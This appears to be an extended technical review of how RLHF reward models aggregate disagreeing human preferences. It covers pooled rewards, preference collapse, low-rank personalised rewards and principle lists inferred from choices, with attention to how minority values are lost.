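Some much worse cases are unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population, which is roughly 2.5 when s is 5. A small minority with intense preferences can cause this. Suppose that 1% of people get a benefit of 1 from one reply and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets nothing from that reply and 0.004 from each of many others. The minority's strong preference then offsets everyone else's faint one, and every pair of replies splits about 50–50. The minority's reply is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the choices don't show which reply it is.

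Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion is at least about s, and it can grow exponentially with s when the chatbot must also stay close to its reference model. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in pairwise comparisons, has a worst-case distortion of about s/2 with or without this requirement. These results are for the worst possible population, so they show how much comparisons can leave out but don't estimate how much is lost in a typical chatbot.

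### From a narrow lead to nearly every answer

So far the loss is in the reward model, which scores A 0.35 above B even though B's average benefit is 0.2 higher. Policy training can then add a separate loss. If the reference model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of A to the tenth power, from 1.42 to about 33, so a reply that wins 58.6% of comparisons makes up 97% of the chatbot's answers.

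Changing the reward and the penalty one at a time separates the two losses. In the table, a person's less preferred reply has a value of zero.

| Score used in training | β | Chance of A | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 1 | 59% | 0.88 |
| Pooled reward | 0.1 | 97% | 0.81 |
| True average benefit | 1 | 45% | 0.91 |
| True average benefit | 0.1 | 12% | 0.98 |

A weak penalty amplifies whatever the reward scores highly, so it raises the average benefit when the reward is right and lowers it when the reward is wrong. Even in the best row of the table, most people get the reply they like less. Giving everyone the reply they prefer would raise the average to 1.8, but that requires a separate reward for each person.

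In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training virtually disregards a minority's preferences. With no penalty (β = 0), a reply that 51% of people prefer would become the chatbot's only answer. They add that a low β may sometimes be useful, because it can rescale the scores of a badly calibrated reward model.

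Collapse can also start in the reference model, even if the reward model is perfect. For two replies, the formula for the trained chatbot reduces to

final odds = reference odds × (reward odds)^(1/β)

The chatbot matches people's choices only if β is 1 and the reference model was equally likely to give either reply. If the reference model was nine times as likely to give A, the chatbot in the example gives A 93% of the time, even with β at 1. If the reference model never gives B, the chatbot won't either, however high the reward for B.

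Xiao and colleagues had two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of replies. Within a pair, the models very often gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect length is responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every word. This makes the finding weaker evidence about values, because a chatbot can express one view in a vast number of ways. A particular religious reply may be very improbable even if religious replies as a group are not.

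The proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the best possible chatbot matches the reward model's probabilities exactly. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish. A version that applies the bonus only to text the reference model finds plausible reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. But Llama's replies more than doubled in length and became less varied by one measure. Matching also preserves the reward model's errors. In the example, a chatbot that matched the reward model would give reply B 41% of the time, although B is the better reply on average.

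Nash learning's worst-case advantage does not extend to minorities. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two groups of almost equal size that want opposite replies. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the slightly larger group its reply, so a tiny shift in group sizes reverses the outcome.

One might want a chatbot to give each reply in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, but Kim and colleagues show that pooled pairwise comparisons do not determine those shares. Suppose half of the raters rank a secular reply first, a mixed one second and a religious one third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody ranks the mixed reply first. Now suppose half rank them mixed, secular, religious and the other half religious, secular, mixed. Every pair still splits 50–50, but half of the raters rank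 the mixed reply first. Kim and colleagues' method works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and has the chatbot give replies roughly in proportion to them.

### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Some critics of using a single reward cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites it but acknowledges that it does not formally apply to RLHF, because the theorem concerns rankings and RLHF fits continuous scores.

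Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, offer an impossibility result about RLHF itself. They compare a chatbot trained on the pooled reward with one trained only for a particular group, and measure how much worse the pooled one does by that group's own reward. For a group that makes up a share η of the raters, they state that

gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

Here ε measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's. D is an upper bound on the size of the reward model's features, and λ measures how much those features vary. L is 1 divided by the smallest probability the chatbot gives to any reply. The gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual.

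The theorem requires unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and one group that is clearly more distant than the rest. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the average choice rates exactly. The earlier example of three 80–20 splits shows that this is not always possible. The last step of the proof also mistakenly uses an earlier bound instead of its square, so ε × (1 − η) should be squared. This correction makes the guaranteed gap smaller but leaves it above zero.

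"Impossibility" here means only that some gap must exist. Chatbots give most possible texts almost no probability, so L is extremely large and the guaranteed gap may be close to zero. Group size also matters less than one might expect, since shrinking a group from 10% to 1% raises (1 − η) only from 0.90 to 0.99.

If two groups want opposite replies to the same prompt, any chatbot that treats everyone alike must disappoint at least one of them, whatever method produced it. So the theorem also doesn't show that the single reward is to blame.

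The paper's experiments are more informative about size. In one, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users, one wanting answers an elementary school pupil could follow and the other wanting answers only a PhD student would understand. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
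|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the two groups were the same size, one score served both moderately well. A ratio of 2 to 1 was enough to make it no better than a coin toss for the minority, while the majority gained only 6 points. The number of minority users fell as the ratio rose, so the minority's result could be due to pooling, a shortage of data, or both. The users were also simulated, and their preferences were far more uniform than real people's.

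In another experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, trained on the pooled reward, wrote positive reviews that were too long, because that reward gave too little weight to brevity. The two preferences did not conflict, since the majority did not care about length and a review that was both positive and short could have pleased everyone. The paper's own method, which trains for whichever group is worst served, produced such reviews.

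### More detail exposes more conflict

A reward model can fail a minority because it cannot tell certain replies apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a richer representation only partly solves this problem, because a model that distinguishes more replies also has more disagreements to fit into one score.

They start from the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts pooled choices than a predictor that knows every choice rate. A reward model sees a reply only through its embedding, so two replies with the same embedding must get the same score. Let p be the true pooled choice rate for a pair of replies, and let q be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

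excess loss = average KL(p, q) + average KL(q, σ(score gap))

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when the model fails to distinguish between different replies. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when no set of scores can reproduce the choice rates available to the model. Both terms measure how well the scores fit people's choices, not how much people benefit. Both are zero in the example with A and B, even though the reward favours the wrong reply.

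The paper illustrates the split with three replies, each described by two yes-or-no features. Two-thirds of people prefer the first reply to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, which can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent, for example if three equal groups rank the replies 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

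An embedding that records only one of the features represents the first and third replies identically, so any score based on it must predict an even split between them, though people prefer the third by two to one. An embedding with both features distinguishes all three replies, but scores still cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Each preference requires a score gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle would add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps around any loop of scores must add up to zero.

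By symmetry, the best prediction with either embedding is 50% for every pair, so the excess loss is 0.082 bits per comparison in both cases. This loss is entirely embedding loss with the coarse embedding and entirely agreement cost with the fine one.

Disagreement among raters can make a single set of scores inaccurate even when their preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier case of secular, mixed and religious replies, 80% of raters firmly hold one order and 20% the reverse. The best-fitting scores predict that 12.5% of people prefer the religious reply to the secular one, but the true figure is 20%. This misfit adds only 0.025 bits per comparison to the average loss, so developers watching the loss would hardly notice that the scores understate the minority by more than a third.

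Dong, Yu and Poupart also prove a lower limit on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ × ℓ² × C

Here e is the average squared error in choice rates that comes from confusing replies with one another. C is the chance that three random replies form a cycle, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair, and ℓ is the smallest score gap implied by any preference in such a cycle. As an embedding becomes finer, e can only fall, while a lower limit on C rises. For the three-reply cycle, the formula's lower bound on the loss is just under a third of the actual loss. This bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the choice rates given to the model.

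If developers can fit the scores as well as possible, switching to a finer embedding that keeps every distinction the coarser one made cannot worsen the total of agreement cost and embedding loss. The model can still give the same scores as before, so the agreement cost may rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls. Under that condition, the paper goes too far in concluding that the best level of detail is often somewhere in the middle and depends on the dataset.

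The experiments confirm that the two parts move in opposite directions. They used simulated raters and three real datasets:

- Jester, in which people rate jokes on a continuous scale
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi
- MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot conversations

For the real data, the researchers used a pretrained language model to turn each joke, sushi type or reply into an embedding, then varied how many dimensions the reward could use. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

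This minimum probably reflects how the researchers obtained the scores, since better fitting would have removed it. They fitted one score to each group of indistinguishable items by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the best fit. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, they kept the chatbot fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group. Real reward models are also fitted imperfectly, so a middling level of detail may still work best in practice, but not because people's preferences conflict.

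Training the embedding and the reward together does not reliably find a good balance. Dong, Yu and Poupart studied a loop that repeatedly fits both to the current replies, then shifts the supply of replies towards those with high scores. They prove that neither the error from confusing replies nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The loop can settle only when every remaining reply has the same score, and the reward then no longer favours any of them. Over ten rounds with simulated raters, the total excess loss rose. Developers may avoid the worst of these problems if they stop after a round or two, or if they keep a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which this loop lacks.

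## Rewards built from a few shared dimensions

If a developer records who made each choice, they no longer have to fit one score to people who disagree. The most direct alternative is to train a separate reward model for each person, but that typically takes thousands of comparisons per person. A low-rank reward is a compromise that gives each person their own mix of the same few functions. Like the bottleneck argument, it assumes that a few quantities can describe most of what people want.

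### Shared functions and personal weights

Recommender systems have long used the same idea. The values people put on replies can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each reply. Nearly all the cells are unknown, because each person has compared only a few replies. But if every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, a handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate the rest of someone's row.

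Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applied this to chatbots. Person u's reward for reply y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K · φ_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the same K functions φ, but each person u has their own weights w. Suppose φ₁ measures religious comfort and φ₂ measures practical detail. A short prayer scores 2 on φ₁ and 0 on φ₂, and a list of practical steps scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 values the prayer at 2 and the list at 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts they will pick the prayer 82% of the time. For someone with weights of −0.5 and 1, the probability is 12%.

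In practice, nobody names the functions in advance. The procedure has three steps:

1. A pretrained reward model turns each prompt and reply into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. This part stays frozen.
2. Each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts the functions and everyone's personal weights together, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible.
3. When a new person arrives, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's K weights.

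The last step is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, so it needs little data. In one test, Bose and colleagues used nine choices per new person.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same design as LoRe, with two useful differences. Its weights can be negative, whereas LoRe's must be zero or more and add up to 1. It also chooses the questions it asks a new person, each time targeting what is most uncertain about that person's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

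They tested the method on 28 volunteers, fitting weights to 15 choices from each and adapting GPT-4o's replies to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted replies to the ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. However, no volunteer compared a reply adapted to them with one adapted to someone else, so some of the advantage could come from changes that most volunteers would have liked.

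### What a limit on dimensions drops

Suppose 95 people share one set of preferences, and another five share a different set that is equally strong but unrelated, so the majority's rating of a reply doesn't help predict the minority's. If we measure total variation by summing the squares of all the values in the table, the majority accounts for 95% of it and the minority for 5%.

With only one shared function, the best choice is the majority's own reward, which keeps 95% of the variation but nothing of what the five want. Their weights are zero, so the model predicts an even split for every choice they make. If people always chose the reply they valued more, the model would still be right 97.5% of the time on average.

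The result depends on how the five people's preferences relate to everyone else's:

| What the five want | Variation kept overall | Variation kept for the five |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated | 95% | 0% |
| Something that partly overlaps (correlation 0.5) | 96% | 27% |
| The exact opposite | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the model keeps little more than what the five have in common with the majority. In the last row, a single function serves everybody because the five get a weight of −1. LoRe's rule does not allow negative weights. Under that rule, one function would give all 100 people the same reward, and representing the five would take a second function, the reverse of the first.

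A low-rank reward can serve a minority that a pooled reward would fail completely, provided the minority disagrees with the majority about something they both care about. If the minority cares about something the majority doesn't, it needs its own function.

A second function may not help the five either. It would describe whichever remaining pattern has the most variation, calculated as the number of people times the square of the strength of their preference. Suppose 60 of the 95 also have a mild preference about length, 0.3 times as strong as the main preference, and half of them like long replies while half like short ones. That pattern has a variation of 60 × 0.3² = 5.4, compared with 5 for the minority, so the second function would describe length.

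This arithmetic is exact for singular value decomposition, the standard way to find the few patterns that explain most of a table. Shenfeld and colleagues use this decomposition as a starting point for training, but the training then fits choices. The five would probably fall further behind, because a very strong preference affects choices only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

Developers usually choose the number of functions by average accuracy, which barely changes when they add a function that only 5% of people need. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions on prompts from PRISM, the survey of 1,500 people. This is weak evidence that values have about six dimensions, because the raters were language models. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people had judged the same replies, and the researchers had to simulate the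 raters. They also allowed only 40 choices per rater, which limits how many weights anyone could estimate.

The shared functions also depend on who the raters were. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied the same design and derived a limit on how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. For m raters who make n choices each, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to

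√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within is how much the loss varies among one person's choices, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more choices from the same raters reduces only the error from V_within, so some error remains until the developer recruits more people. If 1% of people hold a value, a random group of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including none of them. Asking a new person more questions then can't reveal that value, because none of the functions measures it.

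### A non-linear alternative

A weighted sum cannot easily represent tastes that interact, such as liking humour except in replies about illness. Variational preference learning is more flexible. One neural network, the encoder, converts a person's past choices into a list of numbers. A second network computes the reward from that list and a reply's embedding, combining them in whatever way it has learned.

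The encoder gives a range of plausible lists for each person, and training draws from that range at random. This encourages the second network to produce sensible rewards for people who were not in the data. A new person requires only one pass through the encoder, without any fitting.

The extra flexibility has not brought better results so far. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated users, measuring how often personalised replies beat ordinary ones. After five answers from a new user, variational preference learning won 78% of the time and their own method 77%. After 20 answers, the figures were 80% and 85%.

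The method also has trouble when each person has made few choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called posterior collapse, in which the encoder's list carries almost no information about the person. In the paper's tests on PRISM, variational preference learning predicted 59.2% of choices, compared with 60.1% for a pooled reward.

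### A result that did not hold up

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, given about four examples per person, predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce LoRe's accuracies and found a bug in its released code. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a Python list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the rejected reply by its brackets in both the training and test data, and all of LoRe's shared functions converged on this cue.

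Fixing the bug lowered the released code's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. The 98% does not come from LoRe's published tables, but according to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected the published accuracies too. LoRe also showed no advantage in Lee and colleagues' own test on PRISM with a different underlying model, where it predicted 60.0% of choices, against 60.1% for the pooled reward.

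### Separating what people share from what they don't

Eldagla and colleagues also developed a method, Reward Basis Decomposition, that measures how much the personal part of a low-rank reward contributes. It splits each person's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how person u differs. Both can be negative. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population, so comparing results with and without δ_u shows what the personal terms add.

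They first checked that the method could find individual preferences they had planted. They created 60 synthetic users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 replies. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices on new prompts, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91%.

The results for synthetic users also show how much negative weights matter. With one shared function, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89% of choices, while LoRe predicted 51%, which is close to chance. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%, as expected if its second function was the reverse of the first.

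If one function and its reverse can predict 89% of choices, these users must mostly disagree along a single dimension. The test is therefore good evidence that the method handles opposed preferences, but weaker evidence about how it handles minorities who care about something unrelated.

The next test used 200 real people from Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Each person had made at least 50 usable choices in English, and the median was 225. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67.0% of their choices, compared with 64.0% for the pretrained reward model and 60.8% for LoRe. LoRe had largely memorised its training data, on which it was 99.5% accurate.

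All of the gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the variation between runs. The result held when the researchers dropped the penalty that keeps the personal terms small, and when they looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 choices.

Personal terms didn't help with new people either. For 60 people left out of training, the shared reward predicted 66.6% of choices. Adapting it to five choices from each person lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting it to 50 gave 66.1%. On PRISM, with 1,029 people and far fewer choices from each, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

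The researchers also compared the shared reward with directions in the embedding that represent 11 named concepts, to find out what it measures. It matched seven better than chance, including confidence, helpfulness and formatting, but not safety or "values". All the matches were weak, and a concept's direction depended on which language model had written the example texts. For repetition, texts from two language models gave directions that pointed opposite ways. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about which values the shared reward contains.

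### Three readings of the null result

Perhaps the people in these datasets mostly want the same things. With one shared function, anyone whose preferences opposed the majority's should get a negative total weight, but this happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits. Eldagla and colleagues also fitted shared rewards separately to each half of a larger group of 941 people. One half's reward predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, while the other half's own reward predicted 67.2%.

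Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they asked people directly. For *PRISM-X*, they invited 530 of PRISM's participants back after two years to talk to several chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot was trained on everyone's preferences, and another also used personal weights on a set of shared components. Participants preferred both to an ordinary chatbot, but the personal weights added only a marginal gain. Some people's preferences may have changed over those two years, which would make the old weights less useful.

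Kirk and colleagues also point out that people with different preferences may ask different things, so a pooled model can learn which kind of reply suits which kind of prompt. Some of the context that looks hidden is then visible in the prompt, so a personal term has less to explain.

A second possibility is that there was too little data per person. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues added to PRISM's embeddings an artificial feature that one group of people liked and another disliked. With 15 choices per person, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without the feature to 83% with it, while the accuracy of a single reward for everyone stayed at 57%. So 15 choices per person are enough for the method to detect a strong preference that affects most comparisons.

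These choices are too few to reveal a fine-grained value. A value that matters in one comparison in 100 will come up about twice in 225 choices and probably not at all in 15. The researchers say their experiment does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embedding represents differently.

An average over everyone can also hide a gain for a few people. If personal terms raised accuracy by 10 points for 2% of people and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as the result varied between runs. In a sample of 200, 2% is four people. The null result is good evidence that personal terms do little for most people in these datasets, but we can infer little from it about whether they would help a small minority.

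The third possibility is that the embedding had already lost the relevant differences between replies. It came from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone. Such training does little to preserve features that some people like and others dislike, because those opposing tastes cancel out in a single score.

Barreto and colleagues found some evidence of this with synthetic raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features such as a reply's length or its number of adverbs. When training took the raters' identities into account, the resulting functions predicted a new rater's choices about 70% of the time after ten examples. Reweighting the features of a pooled reward model did no better than leaving it unpersonalised, though ten examples may also have been too few to reweight them well.

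Eldagla and colleagues' two checks cannot settle this. Both planted preferences were patterns in the embedding itself, so the checks show that the method can find what the embedding contains. The method could still miss a preference for, say, one mourning custom over another if the embedding represents both customs in nearly the same way.

Lee and colleagues adjusted the whole network, and their method reached 61.8% accuracy on PRISM, 1.7 points above the pooled reward. It represents each person by a range of plausible preferences and gives less influence to choices on which the shared functions disagree. But when they replaced the loss that does this with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled reward. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling individual differences and how much from a training method that copes better with noise.

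### When users clearly disagree

The strongest evidence for personal rewards comes from simulated users. Dong and colleagues, whose tests included a user that a standard reward model failed, compared eight methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | Who the users are | Items on which at least 30% of users dissent |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style | 98% |
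| TL;DR | Five real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 27% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models | 16% |

Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. The best method on average learned an embedding for each user and a network shared by all users. It beat separate models for each user by up to 6% because it could learn from similar users.

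However, for the user whose preferences the standard reward model failed to capture, a separate model did better than the method with the shared network, which captured them only partly. Sharing helps most when other people's choices help predict one's own, which is less true for someone who usually disagrees with them.

These results are compatible with the null result on real people. The minority user was a reward model, so its choices were perfectly consistent, and it supplied far more of them than a person would. Dong and colleagues also adjusted a whole language model instead of relying on a frozen embedding. Their experiment shows that personal rewards can protect a minority under good conditions.

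Simulated users remain common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares personalised reward models on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users. Kirk and colleagues tested how well such users can stand in for people by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they were much worse at predicting a person's individual judgments than that person's own repeated judgments would be. They were also far more alike than the real participants, which makes them a poor substitute for real people in studies of minorities.

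Personal rewards can also weaken values that a developer wants to keep for everyone. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Training on the two simulated datasets lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. The scores barely changed after training on TL;DR, where there was little disagreement to learn.

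A low-rank reward offers a possible safeguard. Barreto and colleagues note that a developer can add functions for agreed aims, such as safety and factual accuracy, to those learned in training. But if personal weights can be negative, a few choices could lead the reward to penalize safety for one user, so the developer would have to use the same fixed weight on the safety function for everyone.

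## Summarising values in written principles and profiles

The shared functions in a low-rank reward are long lists of numbers, so people whose values are missing from them have no way to notice. Anyone can read a summary in plain words. Anthropic's Constitutional AI starts from written principles. Several newer methods do the reverse, using people's choices to write a list of principles or a profile of each person.

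### From choices to a list of principles

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and suggests short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
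2. An algorithm sorts the suggestions into a fixed number of clusters with similar meanings.
3. It picks one suggestion at random from each cluster and discards the rest.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison, and records which reply the principle favours or that it does not apply.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices, along with any that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the others by correct votes minus wrong ones and keeps the top n, which is five in most of the experiments.

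To test the finished list, a language model reads it and uses it to choose between pairs of replies.

### Where a rare principle drops out

A value that matters in only one comparison can still produce a suggestion in step 1, but that suggestion can be lost at several later points. If there are too few clusters, step 2 groups it with unrelated suggestions. If it is one of ten suggestions in its cluster, step 3 has only a 10% chance of keeping it.

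The cut-off in step 5 is stricter than a penalty on description length. Under MDL, a rare exception becomes worth including once there is enough data, but a value that matters in 1% of comparisons will miss a 10% cut-off however many comparisons the developer collects.

The ranking also favours broad principles. If a principle applies to a share c of comparisons and is right in a share a of those, its net gain per comparison is

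c × (2a − 1)

Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the reply that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. It applied to 97.1% of them and was right in 57.1% of those, so its right choices outnumbered its wrong ones by about 14% of all comparisons. A principle that is never wrong would have to apply to about 14% of comparisons to rank as high. A crude rule about length can therefore displace a rule about grief that is always right but rarely applies.

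Minority values that conflict with the majority's drop out because they usually fail to predict raters' choices, even if they often apply. When 80% of raters prefer secular replies, a principle in favour of religious ones predicts the choice correctly only 20% of the time. A pooled reward model would at least record the split as a modest gap in scores. A list of plain rules doesn't include percentages, so a judge that follows it will pick the secular reply every time.

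Strict filtering makes sense because many of the suggestions are useless. When Findeis and colleagues skipped steps 4 and 5 and filled the list with random picks, its accuracy on one synthetic dataset fell from 87% to 52%, roughly chance level. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) reports that the method suggested a principle about a hot sauce: "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq".

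Henneking and Beger asked the model for more general principles and kept the suggestion closest to the centre of each cluster. On data filtered to contain clear preferences, this raised accuracy from 71% to 74%, and grouping similar comparisons beforehand raised it to 76%. On ordinary human judgments of harmlessness, every version stayed at about 61%, while a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 57%. Keeping the most central suggestion also removes the small chance that a random draw would pick an unusual one.

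### How well the lists reconstruct choices

Findeis and colleagues tested 30 comparisons built around three rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Lists of three, five and ten principles recovered 75%, 87% and 90% of the choices, respectively. Although each rule covered a third of the data, three principles were not enough to capture all three rules reliably. Findeis and colleagues compare the length of the list to regularisation, since a short list limits overfitting and a long one has room for principles that apply to few cases.

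They also wrote lists from 65 human choices in the AlpacaEval dataset and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o's choices matched people's 68% of the time when it used a list and 73% when it picked the better reply without one. The model already captured what most people like in more detail than the list could. When the researchers reversed every choice, so that the "people" preferred worse replies, the list raised agreement from 27% to 66%. A list seems most useful for people whose preferences differ from the model's default choices, which could include many minorities.

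To study real groups, the researchers used choices by PRISM participants from two regions. Group A had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and Group B had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low.

| Whose choices | Own group's list | No list | Other group's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 comparisons) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B (80 comparisons) | 61% | 57% | 38% |

Group A's lists favoured concise replies, while Group B's often favoured more detailed ones. Across PRISM as a whole, choosing the more concise and structured reply matched people's preferences only 43% of the time, so a single list for everyone would have dropped Group A's principle of concision.

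These figures overstate how well a list captures a group's values. The researchers tested each list on the same choices they had used to write it. They also included only comparisons in which Group A chose Mistral-7b or Group B rejected Llama-2-7b. People from other regions who chose Mistral-7b might have produced a similar list.

The results for individuals are even weaker. For two Chatbot Arena users, a personal list raised the average number of correctly predicted choices from 10 to 11.2 out of 12 for one and from 8 to 8.5 out of 9 for the other.

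### Asking people for their reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a rater's choice can mislead. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The rater preferred the longer reply and explained in writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, the choice might suggest a liking for detail.

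Bell and colleagues therefore derive half of their list from raters' written reasons. Everyday comparisons seldom involve safety, so they derive the other half from what PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Safety-related words appeared in 2.5% of the raters' reasons and 10.7% of the PRISM answers, and fairness-related words appeared in 0.7% and 11.5%.

Their method gives rare principles a better chance. It scores a principle drawn from raters' reasons by dividing its correct votes by nine more than the number of comparisons where it applies. A principle that is right in all 14 relevant comparisons scores 61%, more than a common one that is right 60% of the time. But Bell and colleagues set the added number in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the penalty grows with the data, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help a rare principle.

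A fair clustering method applied to the PRISM answers aims to keep different groups of values represented, and its smallest clusters have about three statements. So the five people who asked for something like devoutness could in theory have had their own cluster. But the method then keeps only the five clusters whose statements are most alike. None of the ten principles on the final list mentions religion.

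The list did protect harm avoidance, a value that nearly everyone shares but that rarely comes up. Bell and colleagues trained one model on their list and another on a list produced by the original method, which covered clarity, detail and helpfulness but not harm. They gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on the original method's list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its replies, compared with 11% for the other.

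### The same principles, different answers

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared ways of applying the same principles, using six language models and three datasets. In one procedure, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In another, each principle that applied counted as one vote, and the majority decided. The two procedures led to the same choice in only 73% of comparisons.

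The language model was clearly more accurate than the majority vote, but the accuracies imply that it was right only about 57% of the time when the two disagreed. Some of the disagreement is inconsistency, since a model that applied the same principle twice favoured the same reply only 81% of the time. But what a list loses seems to depend partly on how a procedure combines the principles, as well as on which principles it includes.

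Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles. Their version, ICAI+, discards weak suggestions early and has a language model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they succeed and fail. This raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%, and majority voting became nearly as accurate as the language model:

| Who or what decides | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
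| A language model that reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| A majority of the principles that apply | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |

The choice of procedure could decide whether an exception has any effect. Suppose a grieving user mentions their faith, and the list has three principles: be brief, stay neutral on religion, and, as an exception, offer religious comfort to believers. If the first two favour the secular reply, the exception loses a majority vote by two to one. It wins under the procedure in the last row if it is the most accurate of the three, but that procedure is slightly less accurate on average. If a language model makes the choice, either reply could win, and Clifford and colleagues warn that the model may fill gaps in the list with its own preferences.

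ICAI+ also has a lower cut-off for rare principles than the original method, at 2% or 4% of comparisons instead of 10%. However, it checks each principle on at most 100 comparisons. A principle that matters in 1% of cases will come up about once in that sample, so it will usually still miss the cut-off.

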